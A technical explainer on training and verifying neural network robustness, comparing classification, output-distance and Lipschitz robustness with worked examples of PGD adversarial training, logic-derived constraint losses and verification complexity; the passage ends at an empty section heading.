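# Classification, Output-Distance and Lipschitz Robustness as Separate Training Goals

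## How a network is trained to behave well around a data point

The robustness of a neural network is its tendency to keep behaving properly when its input changes slightly. Research on robustness grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network give the wrong answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack had changed the pixels of each image.

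More data of the same kind does not obviously make a network robust, because robustness concerns inputs that are not in the data. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, make this point by writing robustness as a formula that begins "for all x", where x ranges over every input near a data point. Almost none of those inputs belong to the data set, so developers have to state the robustness requirement separately and build it into training. "Robust" can refer to several different requirements, though the training methods for them share most of their techniques.

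### Outputs, losses and distances

A neural network is a function with numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A regression network returns a quantity instead of a class, such as the position to which a drone should shift its centre of mass.

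A classifier small enough to work out by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B:

logit of A = 3x₁ + x₂  
logit of B = −x₁ + 3x₂

The clean input, the unperturbed data point around which the network should be robust, is (0.5, 0.5), and its true class is A. At this point, the logits are 2 for A and 1 for the other class, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, is 1.

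Training lowers a loss, a number that grows with the network's error. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. Here it is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and it would be zero if the network gave class A a probability of 1. Regression networks commonly use the squared difference between output and target.

A norm measures how far apart two inputs are. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, while the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance. A move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6) has length 0.1 under ℓ∞ and about 0.14 under ℓ2. The ε-ball around a clean input contains every input within distance ε of it under the chosen norm. Under ℓ∞ this ball is a cube, or a square in two dimensions. With ε = 0.1, the ball around (0.5, 0.5) is the square where both coordinates run from 0.4 to 0.6. For an image whose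 pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the same ε lets every pixel change at once by up to a tenth of that range.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the clean inputs. Mądry and colleagues put the worst loss in the ball in its place:

minimise over the weights: the average, over data points, of [ the maximum, over x in the ε-ball, of the loss at x with the true label ]

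The maximisation inside the brackets is the inner search. If its true value is small enough at a data point, no permitted perturbation of that point can make the network misclassify it. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a network of useful size, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. Training therefore uses an approximation, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), applied here to increase the loss rather than reduce it.

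PGD starts at a point in the ball, which Mądry and colleagues choose at random. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure as starting at the clean input. With the weights held fixed, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It moves each coordinate by a fixed step in the direction given by the sign of that coordinate's gradient component. It then projects any coordinate that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value and repeats the cycle.

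In the example, the gradient at the clean input is about (−1.08, 0.54), with signs (−1, +1), so lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both increase the loss for class A. With a step of 0.04, the first two steps reach (0.46, 0.54) and (0.42, 0.58). The third would land outside the ball at (0.38, 0.62), so projection moves it to the corner (0.4, 0.6). The loss there is 0.51, up from 0.31 at the clean input. The logits are 1.8 and 1.4, so the network still predicts class A, but the margin has fallen from 1 to 0.4.

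For a network this simple, that corner is the worst point. For realistic networks, the evidence is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They inferred that other attacks using only gradients would probably not do much better, though isolated higher peaks might exist. Their search on MNIST took 40 steps of 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3. The clustering they observed was in cross-entropy loss, so the result may not hold for a search that maximises another quantity.

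Once the search has stopped, training treats the point it found as an ordinary training example, computing the gradient of the loss there with respect to the weights and updating them to reduce the loss. At the corner in the example, the network gives the wrong class, B, a probability of 0.40. With cross-entropy loss, the update pushes A's logit up and B's down with a strength equal to that probability, compared with 0.27 at the clean input. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst point, but it assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the observation that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

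### From a formula to a loss

Training can have goals other than low cross-entropy at the worst point. An engineer may want the output to stay within fixed limits, or to rule out one dangerous answer while allowing any other. Property-driven training takes such a requirement, written as a logical formula, and translates it into a constraint loss that gradient methods can reduce.

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, proposed a translation that much later work uses or modifies. Its basic piece is a comparison between two quantities, t ≤ t′, which becomes

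max(0, t − t′)

The loss is zero if the comparison holds and otherwise equals the amount by which it fails. Joining two conditions with "and" adds their losses, and joining them with "or" multiplies their losses, so the total is zero exactly when the whole formula is true.

If the constraint in the example requires that B's logit not exceed A's, the constraint loss at the corner (0.4, 0.6) is max(0, 1.4 − 1.8) = 0. With a wider ball of ε = 0.2, the worst corner is (0.3, 0.7), where the logits are 1.6 for A and 1.8 for B. The network classifies this point as B, and the constraint loss is 0.2.

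The words "for all x in the ball" have no direct translation into a sum or a product, because the ball contains infinitely many points. The inner search takes their place: if the worst point meets the demand, so do all the others. The full training loss is then

α × (prediction loss at the clean input) + β × (constraint loss at the worst point found)

Casadio and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.2, which gives 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.35 in the wider ball. Fixed weights are somewhat arbitrary, since a constraint loss can be on a very different scale from cross-entropy. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) instead reset the weight during training so that the constraint's gradient is half as long as the prediction loss's gradient. Both methods compute the prediction loss on the clean input and use the worst-case input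 only for the constraint. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues set it up, computes the prediction loss itself on the worst-case input.

Fischer and colleagues took the ball out of the formula and used the projection step to enforce it. They found that including it in the formula ("if x is within ε, then ...") made optimisation hard, because the distance term and the output term differ in size and the larger one dominates the gradient steps.

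The expression max(0, t − t′) is flat wherever the demand holds, so a search that tries to increase it gets no direction when it starts at a point that meets the demand. Fischer and colleagues avoid this flat region by minimising the loss of the formula's negation. The 2026 logic of Flinkow and colleagues avoids it by dropping the cut-off at zero, so the value becomes more negative as the demand is met by a wider margin, which gives the search a slope to follow.

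### Region, property and search

Every method of this kind requires choosing a region of inputs, a property that outputs in that region should have, and a way to find points that violate it. Names such as "adversarial training" or "PGD training" tend to blur these three choices. Casadio and colleagues stress that the search method is independent of the property. The same PGD procedure can search for a changed class or for an output that has moved too far, depending on the quantity it maximizes.

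The separation is easier to see outside image recognition. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a gliding drone, a regression network with six inputs (velocities, pitch and position) and one output. They required, among other things, that the output be at least 0.187 whenever the drone is far above its intended path, which makes it pitch down. The region is a box of flight states whose sides have different lengths, because a metre and a degree of pitch are not interchangeable. The property is a lower limit on the output, so there is no class to preserve, and the limit does not depend on the network's output at a clean input. For the search, they used PGD with the projection adapted to boxes.

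### Measuring success

After training, someone has to check whether the property holds. This test, like training, requires choosing a search method. Casadio and colleagues defined three measures for it.

Constraint accuracy is the share of samples drawn uniformly at random from the ball around each data point that meet the property. Constraint security is the share of data points for which an attack, usually PGD, fails to find a violation. Constraint satisfaction is the share of data points for which the property holds at every point of the ball. Only a proof can establish constraint satisfaction. This requires a verifier, a program such as Marabou that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. Verification takes so much computation that researchers use small networks and set time limits. Flinkow and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per case in their 2026 experiments and recorded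 unresolved cases as "unknown".

If the property holds throughout a ball, no attack can succeed there, so satisfaction implies security. The converse is false, because an attack may miss a violation. Random sampling can't be strictly ranked against attacks, because a sample can hit a violation that an attack misses, but in practice it is by far the most lenient of the three tests. With random sampling, Casadio and colleagues measured a constraint accuracy of 100% for a bounded change in output and over 98% for a true-class score that stays above a threshold. They set the measure aside as deceptive. For an accurate network without special training, Marabou could prove the robustness properties they tested for at most 1.5% of images.

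Later experiments found a gap between results on random samples and under attack within a single network. In 2025 Flinkow and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier with no robustness training, requiring that no output change by more than 0.05 within a ball of radius 0.3. The network met this requirement 85.64% of the time on random samples and 0.49% of the time under attack. In the 2026 paper, the class had to stay the same within a ball of radius 0.2, and the baseline network scored 94.0% on random samples, 0% under attack and 0% under verification.

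Random perturbations can miss violations largely because the input has many dimensions. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can raise or lower a score by up to one unit, an attacker who makes every pixel push the score the same way moves it by 784. A uniformly random perturbation typically moves it by about 16, because the pixels' effects mostly cancel. Random sampling will therefore hardly ever find a violation that needs even a tenth of the attacker's effect.

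Attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is, though less often. Flinkow and colleagues trained one group of networks with a constraint loss from Gödel logic, a system in which truth values run from 0 to 1, and then attacked them twice. An attack that tried to increase that same loss found no violation for 94.7% of images, while an attack that tried to increase Flinkow and colleagues' own loss found none for only 0.3%. Both attacks used the same networks, region and property (that the class stays the same), and the verifier could not prove the property for any of the images. A high security figure such as 94.7% therefore means little unless the reader knows which loss the attack tried to increase.

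### Three things "robust" can mean

A network can be trained for any of three kinds of robustness around a clean input. Classification robustness requires every input in the ball to receive the correct class, so it does not apply to regression networks. Output-distance robustness requires that no input in the ball move the output by more than a fixed amount, even if the class changes. Several papers call this "standard robustness", but "output-distance robustness" is more descriptive. Lipschitz robustness requires that the output move by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input has moved, so the limit is tighter for smaller input changes.

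Within its ball of radius 0.1, the two-input classifier meets some robustness criteria and fails others. It has classification robustness because it answers A everywhere in the ball. It fails output-distance robustness if no logit may change by more than 0.3, because B's logit rises by 0.4 at the corner (0.4, 0.6). It also exceeds that limit at (0.6, 0.6), where A's logit rises by 0.4, even though this change makes the network more confident in the right answer. It has Lipschitz robustness if the output may change by at most four times as much as the input, with both changes measured by their largest coordinate, but not if the limit is three times.

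## The definitions, and which implies which

Classification robustness also has a stronger form, which makes four properties to compare. In the formulas below, x₀ is the clean input, y is its true class, and f(x) is the list of numbers the network returns for x. Single bars measure the distance between inputs and double bars the distance between outputs. Both use the ℓ∞ norm, also called the max norm, unless the text names another. For every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε:

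Classification robustness: the largest entry of f(x) belongs to class y  
Strong classification robustness: the softmax probability of y at x is greater than η  
Output-distance robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ  
Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L · |x − x₀|

Both forms of classification robustness compare the network's output with the true label. Output-distance and Lipschitz robustness compare it with f(x₀), the network's output at the clean input, whether or not f(x₀) is correct. A network that returns the same output for every input therefore has perfect output-distance and Lipschitz robustness, with δ = 0 and L = 0, although it has learned nothing. It has classification robustness only around data points whose true label matches its constant prediction.

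Some authors also compare the class with the network's own answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier robust at a point if its prediction there holds throughout the ball, and they stress that this stable prediction may be wrong. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, defines two versions. In the first, the person who poses the question specifies the class, while the second allows any class that stays the same across the ball. The two versions coincide when the network classifies the clean input correctly.

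Some constraints measure output distance from the true label instead of from f(x₀). Casadio and colleagues object that this penalises a network whose output is steady around x₀ but wrong, so the robustness term in the loss also trains for accuracy. They add that strong classification robustness cannot avoid the problem, because finding the network's own class requires the argmax operation (picking the largest entry), which has no useful gradient. This seems too pessimistic, because the predicted class at the clean input is constant during the search for a point that violates the constraint, so training could compute it once and hold it fixed.

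In the Lipschitz condition, "output" has to mean the scores behind the class label. The label itself jumps at a decision boundary, so it can't satisfy the condition everywhere unless the classifier always gives the same answer, as Brau and colleagues note. The scores can be logits or softmax probabilities, and a network may satisfy the condition for one but not the other.

### Four small networks

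Four networks with a single input x are enough to separate the properties. Each has two classes and logits (g(x), 0). Class 1 is the true class, so its margin is g(x). The clean input is 0, and the settings are ε = 0.1, δ = 1, L = 10 and η = 0.52. Output distances are between logits.

| Network | g(x) | Range of g in the ball | Largest output change | Largest ratio of output to input change | Classification | Strong classification | Output-distance | Lipschitz |
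|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 30x | 2 to 8 | 3 | 30 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| B | 0.3 − 5x | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| C | 5 + 0.8 · clamp(x/0.01, −1, 1) | 4.2 to 5.8 | 0.8 | 80 | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| D | 5 + 5x | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 | holds | holds | holds | holds |

Network A has a steep slope, but its output at the center of the ball is so far from the decision boundary that no input in the ball brings it there. Network B has a gentle slope, but its output is almost on the boundary at the center and crosses it at x = 0.06.

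The clamp in C limits its argument to between −1 and 1, so the output rises by 0.8 as x goes from 0 to 0.01 and then stays level. A real network can compute the clamp with two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero: clamp(z, −1, 1) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. At x = 0.01, C has moved by 0.8, but the Lipschitz bound allows a change of only 0.1. The bound doesn't reach 0.8 until x = 0.08.

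### Proofs and counterexamples

Lipschitz robustness with constant L gives output-distance robustness with δ = Lε. The proof is one line: inside the ball |x − x₀| is at most ε, so

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L · |x − x₀| ≤ Lε

C shows that the converse fails. Lipschitz robustness amounts to output-distance robustness at every radius at once. The output may move by at most 1 within distance 0.1, at most 0.1 within distance 0.01, and so on down to zero. C stays within the limit at the full radius but exceeds it at smaller radii.

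Casadio and colleagues make a stronger claim, that some models with output-distance robustness have no Lipschitz robustness for any L, because x can come arbitrarily close to x₀. This would require a function that jumps or becomes infinitely steep at the clean input. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. C, for example, is Lipschitz robust with L = 80. So an ordinary network with output-distance robustness for a given δ is Lipschitz robust for some L, but not necessarily for L = δ/ε.

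That step is valid if the network is affine on the ball, meaning that its output there is Wx plus a constant for a fixed matrix W. Take any nonzero displacement v from the clean input, no longer than ε. Stretching v to length ε multiplies the output change Wv by ε/|v|, and the stretched change is at most δ. The original change is therefore at most (δ/ε) · |v|, which is Lipschitz robustness with L = δ/ε. The two-input classifier from the previous section is affine, and its largest logit change in a ball of radius 0.1 is 0.4, which matches its Lipschitz constant of 0.4/0.1 = 4. A ReLU network is piecewise affine, so the converse holds around any clean input whose whole ball lies within one piece. C doesn't meet this condition because it bends at x = ±0.01, well inside the ball.

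Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η is at least 1/2. If the true class has a probability above 1/2, the others share less than 1/2, so none of them can be larger. The implication can fail when η is below 1/2. With three classes and η = 0.4, probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 meet the threshold for the first class, but the network predicts the second. The proof also requires the outputs to be probabilities. The networks that Casadio and colleagues trained instead output raw scores clamped between −100 and 100, because Marabou could not handle softmax. A raw score of 0.6 for the true class exceeds a threshold of 0.52, but the network predicts another class if that class scores 3.

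Output-distance robustness guarantees classification robustness only when the clean margin is above 2δ. If no logit moves by more than δ, the true class's logit falls by at most δ and any rival's rises by at most δ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2δ. Here 2δ is 2, so C and D qualify with a margin of 5, but B does not, with a margin of 0.3. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which calls the property "ε-δ-robustness", presents it as a way to avoid misclassifying slightly perturbed images. B shows that this is true only for images with enough margin.

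Brau and colleagues state the corresponding rule for Lipschitz bounds. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L under an ℓp norm, the predicted class cannot change within the radius

margin / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Under the max norm, q is 1, so the radius is margin/(2L). This is the 2δ rule with δ equal to L times the radius. Under the Euclidean norm, the 2 becomes √2, because limiting the total length of the change prevents two logits from both moving by the full amount in opposite directions.

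Classification robustness does not imply output-distance robustness, even when the margin is large. A keeps its class by a wide margin, yet its output moves three times as far as δ allows. Casadio and colleagues conclude that neither form of classification robustness is stronger or weaker than output-distance or Lipschitz robustness. A and B confirm this for thresholds chosen independently of the margin.

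### Logits or probabilities

A fails output-distance robustness on logits because its logit moves by 3. Its softmax probability for class 1 falls from 0.993 at the clean input to 0.881 at the worst point, a change of 0.113. B's logit moves by only 0.5, but B starts where softmax is steepest, so its probability falls from 0.574 to 0.450, a change of 0.124. If no probability may change by more than 0.12, A passes and B fails, the reverse of their results on logits. The Lipschitz results also reverse if the limit on probabilities is L = 1.2.

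This is because softmax saturates when one logit is far above the others, so a large change in a confident network's logits barely changes the probabilities.

A bound on the change in logits also bounds the change in probabilities. If every logit moves by at most δ, no probability moves by more than δ/2; this follows from the derivatives of softmax. The converse is false, because adding the same number to every logit, however large, leaves the probabilities unchanged.

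The properties are also less independent when the outputs are probabilities than when they are logits. Strong classification robustness keeps the true class's probability at or above η and every other probability at or below 1 − η. No probability can then change by more than 1 − η, so η = 0.95 guarantees output-distance robustness with δ = 0.05, while η = 0.52 guarantees it only with δ = 0.48, which is a weak guarantee. Conversely, output-distance robustness preserves the classification of any image whose true class has a probability above 1/2 + δ before perturbation.

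### Images the network is unsure about

Casadio and colleagues argue that output distance is a better measure of robustness than the predicted class when an image is uncertain. In their example, a network gives one handwritten 7 an 85% chance of being a 7 and another, which could pass for a 9, only 51%. They then imagine perturbations that change these figures. The last column below adds the change in the gap between the logits for 7 and 9, assuming these two classes share all the probability.

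| Probability of a 7 | Class | Change in probability | Change in logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | stays 7 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 85% to 45% | becomes 9 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 51% to 91% | stays 7 | 0.40 | 2.27 |
| 51% to 49% | becomes 9 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

On the clear image, both properties allow the small change and rule out the large one. They differ on the unclear image, where classification robustness allows the large jump to 91% but rules out the small drop to 49%. Casadio and colleagues regard both of these classification robustness results as errors.

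The agreement on clear images depends on the numbers chosen. A fall from 85% to 60% keeps the class but violates any output-distance bound with δ below 0.25. With logits as the output, an output-distance bound can also allow a change of class. If only the logit of 7 moves and δ is 2, the fall from 85% to 45% is within the bound, while the rise from 51% to 91% exceeds it.

For the unclear image, which verdict is better depends on how the output is used. A car that reads a speed-limit sign acts on the class, so a drop from 51% to 49% can change its speed. A radiologist who sees the probabilities would treat 51% and 49% alike, but would have good reason to distrust a jump to 91% after an invisible change. The claim therefore holds for systems that use the probabilities, but not for those that act on the class alone. Ordinary data sets give each image only one label, so they cannot show which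 probability would have been right.

Casadio and colleagues make a stronger argument about data points near a decision boundary. If two images with different labels lie less than 2ε apart, their ε-balls overlap, and no network can give the shared inputs both classes. Classification robustness is then a contradictory training goal. They consider this rare in practice, since most data sets assign each image a single clear class. The problem is worse when the requirement covers the whole input space. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) describe this requirement, called global robustness, in *Robustness of Neural Networks* and reject it as too strong. A chain of short steps connects any two images, so if no short step may change the class, every image must have the same class. Wurm finds exceptions only in artificial functions that have a strip between the classes where both scores tie.

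Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, deal with uncertain images by writing confidence, the softmax probability in percent, into the property. They propose three variants, each of which must hold for every x in the ball:

Relaxed robustness: the class is the same as at x₀, or the network's confidence in its answer at x is below τ  
Strong robustness: if the clean confidence is at least τ₁, the class stays the same and the confidence in it stays above τ₂  
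Smoothness: the confidence in the clean input's predicted class changes by less than τ

The examples come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each colour value may change by up to 16/255. One network was 86% confident that a photograph showed a horse, but it classified a perturbed copy as a deer, with 24% confidence in deer and 20% in horse. The network therefore fails the ordinary test, but it passes relaxed robustness at τ = 80 because no misclassified copy in the ball reached 80% confidence. Another photograph kept the class "ship" while confidence dropped from 96% to 22%. This case passes the ordinary and relaxed tests but fails strong robustness if confidence may fall no lower than 30%. For a photograph of a truck, perturbations could move confidence from 51% to 97% or to 4%, which violates smoothness.

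Relaxed robustness is a weaker requirement than an unchanged class. Its drawback is that it doesn't depend on the network's initial confidence, so at τ = 80 it would also allow the clear 7 that falls from 85% to 45%. Smoothness is output-distance robustness applied to a single probability. Afzal and colleagues present it as a simplified case of Lipschitz robustness, but its formula has no input distance.

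Verifiers work best with linear conditions, but softmax contains exponentials, so Afzal and colleagues replace each confidence threshold with a gap between logits. For relaxed robustness at τ = 80, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the top logit leads the runner-up by less than this, confidence must be below 80%, so a proof that uses the gap also holds for the original property. A counterexample may not carry over, because a lead of 1.39 can mean only 31% confidence with ten classes, when the other eight logits are as high as the runner-up. The earlier *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) approximated softmax with straight-line pieces, but the error grew with the number of classes, so the method could handle only two to five.

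### Choosing the thresholds

Each property needs a value for ε, which is fairly easy to interpret because on images it is the largest change in any pixel. Classification robustness needs no other parameter, so Casadio and colleagues rate it the most interpretable. They place output-distance and strong classification robustness in the middle and Lipschitz robustness last.

The threshold η is a probability, so it can be interpreted on its own, but the same η can correspond to different margins in different networks. With two classes, η = 0.52 requires a margin of 0.08. With ten classes, the required margin is between 0.08 and 2.28, depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the other nine.

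In a controller's output, δ can be a physical quantity, such as a distance or an angle, but it has no fixed scale in a classifier's logits. For example, dividing both of A's logits by ten gives g = 0.5 + 3x, which makes the same decision as A for every input, and this version passes all four tests. A developer who sets δ for logits therefore has to compare it with the margins the network produces. Casadio and colleagues used δ = 10, which guarantees that the class stays the same only where the clean margin exceeds 20.

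L has the difficulties of both scales because it relates a distance between outputs to a distance between inputs. Casadio and colleagues ask what it would mean for two output distributions to differ by at most twice the distance between two images, and they doubt that most domains have an answer. The radius rule of Brau and colleagues gives part of an answer. For B, with margin 0.3 and L = 10, it guarantees that the class stays the same within a distance of 0.3/20 = 0.015. The class actually changes at 0.06, so the guarantee is conservative, but it is in the same units as ε.

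The product Lε can also be used to compare how strict different settings are. Casadio and colleagues paired L = 10 with ε = 0.1, which allows the output to move by at most 1. Their output-distance constraint, with δ = 10, allowed ten times as much movement, so the two constraints differed in strictness as well as in form.

### One fixed point or all pairs

The robustness property is weaker than the Lipschitz condition in mathematics textbooks because it compares each input only with x₀, while the textbook condition compares every pair of inputs. Wurm's extreme example is a function that equals x at every rational number and 0 at every irrational one. Between 0 and any other input, the function's output never changes by more than the input does, yet the function is discontinuous everywhere except at 0.

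No network computes that function, but a ReLU network can show the same gap on a smaller scale. Suppose g stays at 5 until x = 0.06, rises to 5.5 by x = 0.061 and then stays level. At x = 0.061 the output has moved by 0.5, less than the 0.61 that L = 10 allows, so the network has Lipschitz robustness around 0 even though its slope between 0.06 and 0.061 is 500.

Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, define the stronger version, local Lipschitzness, for all pairs x and x′ in the ball:

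‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · |x − x′|

Setting x′ = x₀ gives the weaker, one-point property with the same L. Conversely, the one-point property and the triangle inequality guarantee only that the outputs for two inputs in the ball differ by at most 2Lε, however close the inputs are. The distinction disappears if the one-point property holds around every input in the space. One can then cut the line between any two inputs into steps shorter than ε and add up the bounds, which gives the textbook condition, as Wurm notes.

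The all-pairs version is also harder to check with existing tools, because it relates two runs of the network, so a verifier needs a copy of the network for each input. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications, warns that the verifier Marabou accepts only one occurrence of the network per specification. For the one-point properties, a developer can work around this limit by computing f(x₀) first and inserting the result, since f(x₀) is a fixed list of numbers.

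### The difficulty of proving each property

For ReLU networks under the max norm, Wurm proves that checking classification, output-distance or Lipschitz robustness is co-NP-complete. A yes-or-no question belongs to co-NP if every "no" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here, the certificate records which ReLU units are active at some violating input and which output condition fails. With these fixed, the network is affine, and linear programming can quickly confirm that such an input exists. "Complete" means that every other question in co-NP can be translated into any of these three. No known algorithm answers all such questions in time polynomial in the size of the network.

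The max norm matters because it keeps every condition linear. The certificate also works for the norm that sums the coordinate changes, although Wurm leaves open whether Lipschitz robustness is co-NP-complete under that norm. The certificate fails for Euclidean distance because the conditions become quadratic. If the whole network is affine, all the checks take polynomial time.

Wurm also translates the properties into one another. To turn an output-distance question into a classification question, he builds a larger network whose outputs are all the differences between f(x) and f(x₀), taken with both signs, plus a constant output δ. The constant is the largest output throughout the ball exactly when no difference exceeds δ. For network A at x = 0.1, the differences are 3, −3, 0 and 0, and the constant is 1. The largest output is 3, so the new network changes class and A fails the output-distance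 test. For B, no difference exceeds 0.5, so the constant is always the largest output.

The reverse translation adds a unit that is zero while the true class leads and positive when a rival overtakes it. In A this unit stays at zero throughout the ball, whereas in B it reaches 0.2. Classification robustness is then output-distance robustness of this unit with δ = 0, plus a check that the unit is zero at the clean input. The two properties are still independent for a fixed network, because each translation changes the network. Without the added unit, A keeps its class but fails the distance bound.

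Verification is hard even for very small networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer and a single output stays below a given value on a region is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in co-NP. Even approximating a Lipschitz constant over all pairs of inputs within any fixed factor is NP-hard for ReLU networks with three layers, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). The proof builds networks whose constant is zero exactly when a hard yes-or-no question has the answer "no", so any such approximation would answer the question by distinguishing zero from a positive number. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound with little computation, but Brau and colleagues warn that this bound is usually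 far too large to be useful for a network trained in the ordinary way.

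## Training for an unchanged class

Classification robustness is a condition on the arg max, the operation that picks the class with the largest logit, and gradient methods cannot use the arg max directly. Suppose the loss is 1 where the network gives the wrong class and 0 where it gives the right one. For network B, whose margin is 0.3 − 5x, this loss is 0 up to x = 0.06 and 1 beyond it, with zero slope on both sides of the step. A search that starts at the clean input therefore has no gradient to follow toward the violation at larger x. Even if the search finds the violation by luck, the gradient with respect to the weights is also zero, so it does not show how to change them to remove the violation.

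DL2, the translation from logic to losses described earlier, can express classification robustness, although Casadio and colleagues conclude that it cannot. "The largest logit belongs to class y" means that y's logit exceeds every other logit, which is a list of comparisons joined by "and". Vehicle's tutorial writes the property this way, and Fischer and colleagues do the same when they search for inputs that a network assigns to a chosen class. Apart from a special term for ties, DL2 turns each comparison into max(0, other logit − y's logit), and the sum of these terms is a usable loss. It is one of several substitutes for the arg max, which differ mainly in where their gradients vanish.

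### Cross-entropy and the margin

Write z_j for the logit of class j, p_j for its softmax probability and y for the true class. Cross-entropy is −ln p_y, or ln(Σ e^(z_j)) − z_y, and its gradient with respect to the logits is

true class: p_y − 1  
every other class j: p_j

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) describes the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits as "prediction - target". The weight update goes against this gradient, so it raises the true logit with strength 1 − p_y and lowers each rival logit with strength p_j. The inner search follows the gradient to find inputs that lower the true logit and raise the rival logits, giving the most weight to the most probable rivals.

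Both effects fade as the network becomes confident. With two classes and a margin of 5, the gradient on the true logit has a magnitude of only 0.007. This affects the weight updates more than the search for adversarial examples, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and takes a full step however small the gradient is. The search stalls only if rounding makes the probabilities exactly 1 and 0. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) notes that attacks can fail against overconfident networks for this reason, and that the practical remedy is to compute the gradient from the logits.

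A margin loss does that. It is the largest rival logit minus the true logit, so its gradient is −1 for the true class, +1 for the nearest rival and 0 for all the others, and it never fades. But it jumps whenever a different rival becomes the nearest. *MMA Training* (2018), which aims to increase each data point's distance from the decision boundary, found these gradients unstable in practice. It replaces the largest rival logit with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of the sum of the rivals' exponentials. The resulting soft margin loss is closely related to cross-entropy:

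gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p_y) × gradient of the soft margin loss

The two losses therefore give the search the same direction at every input. They differ in the weight update, where points that the network already classifies confidently and correctly contribute less under cross-entropy. With two classes, there is only one incorrect class, so the soft and hard margins are identical.

With more classes, the hard margin and cross-entropy can disagree about which input is worst. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a ball in a ten-class problem contains two candidate inputs. At the first, the true class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. At the second, the true class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51. Cross-entropy is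 2.21 at the first and 0.71 at the second, so a search that maximizes it chooses the first, which the network classifies correctly, and misses the second, which the network misclassifies. A search using the margin loss chooses the second.

Robey and colleagues conclude that the search and the weight update should use different losses. For each wrong class, their search maximises that class's logit minus the true class's logit, then keeps the input with the largest difference. The weight update then lowers the cross-entropy at that input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same case. Where the actual worst-case cross-entropy is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true class has more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so the mismatch is harmless.

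Their experiments on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, support using the margin as a search target. A network trained with ten-step PGD correctly classified 46.7% of test images under a ten-step cross-entropy attack and 43.6% under a ten-step margin attack. The margin attack takes more computation because it runs nine searches per image. However, quadrupling the steps of the cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy only to 45.9%, so computation alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

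The case for training on the inputs that the margin search finds is weaker. When Robey and colleagues kept the best version of each network from the whole training run, the network trained on those inputs scored 44.5% under the margin attack, less than one percentage point above the ordinary network. The gap was wider at the end of training, when the ordinary network had fallen to 40.2%, a decline known as robust overfitting, and the other network scored 44.4%.

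Another option is to change the loss in the weight update. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes a loss that is never smaller than cross-entropy and penalises small margins more heavily but, like cross-entropy, tends to zero as the margin grows.

### Losses with a threshold

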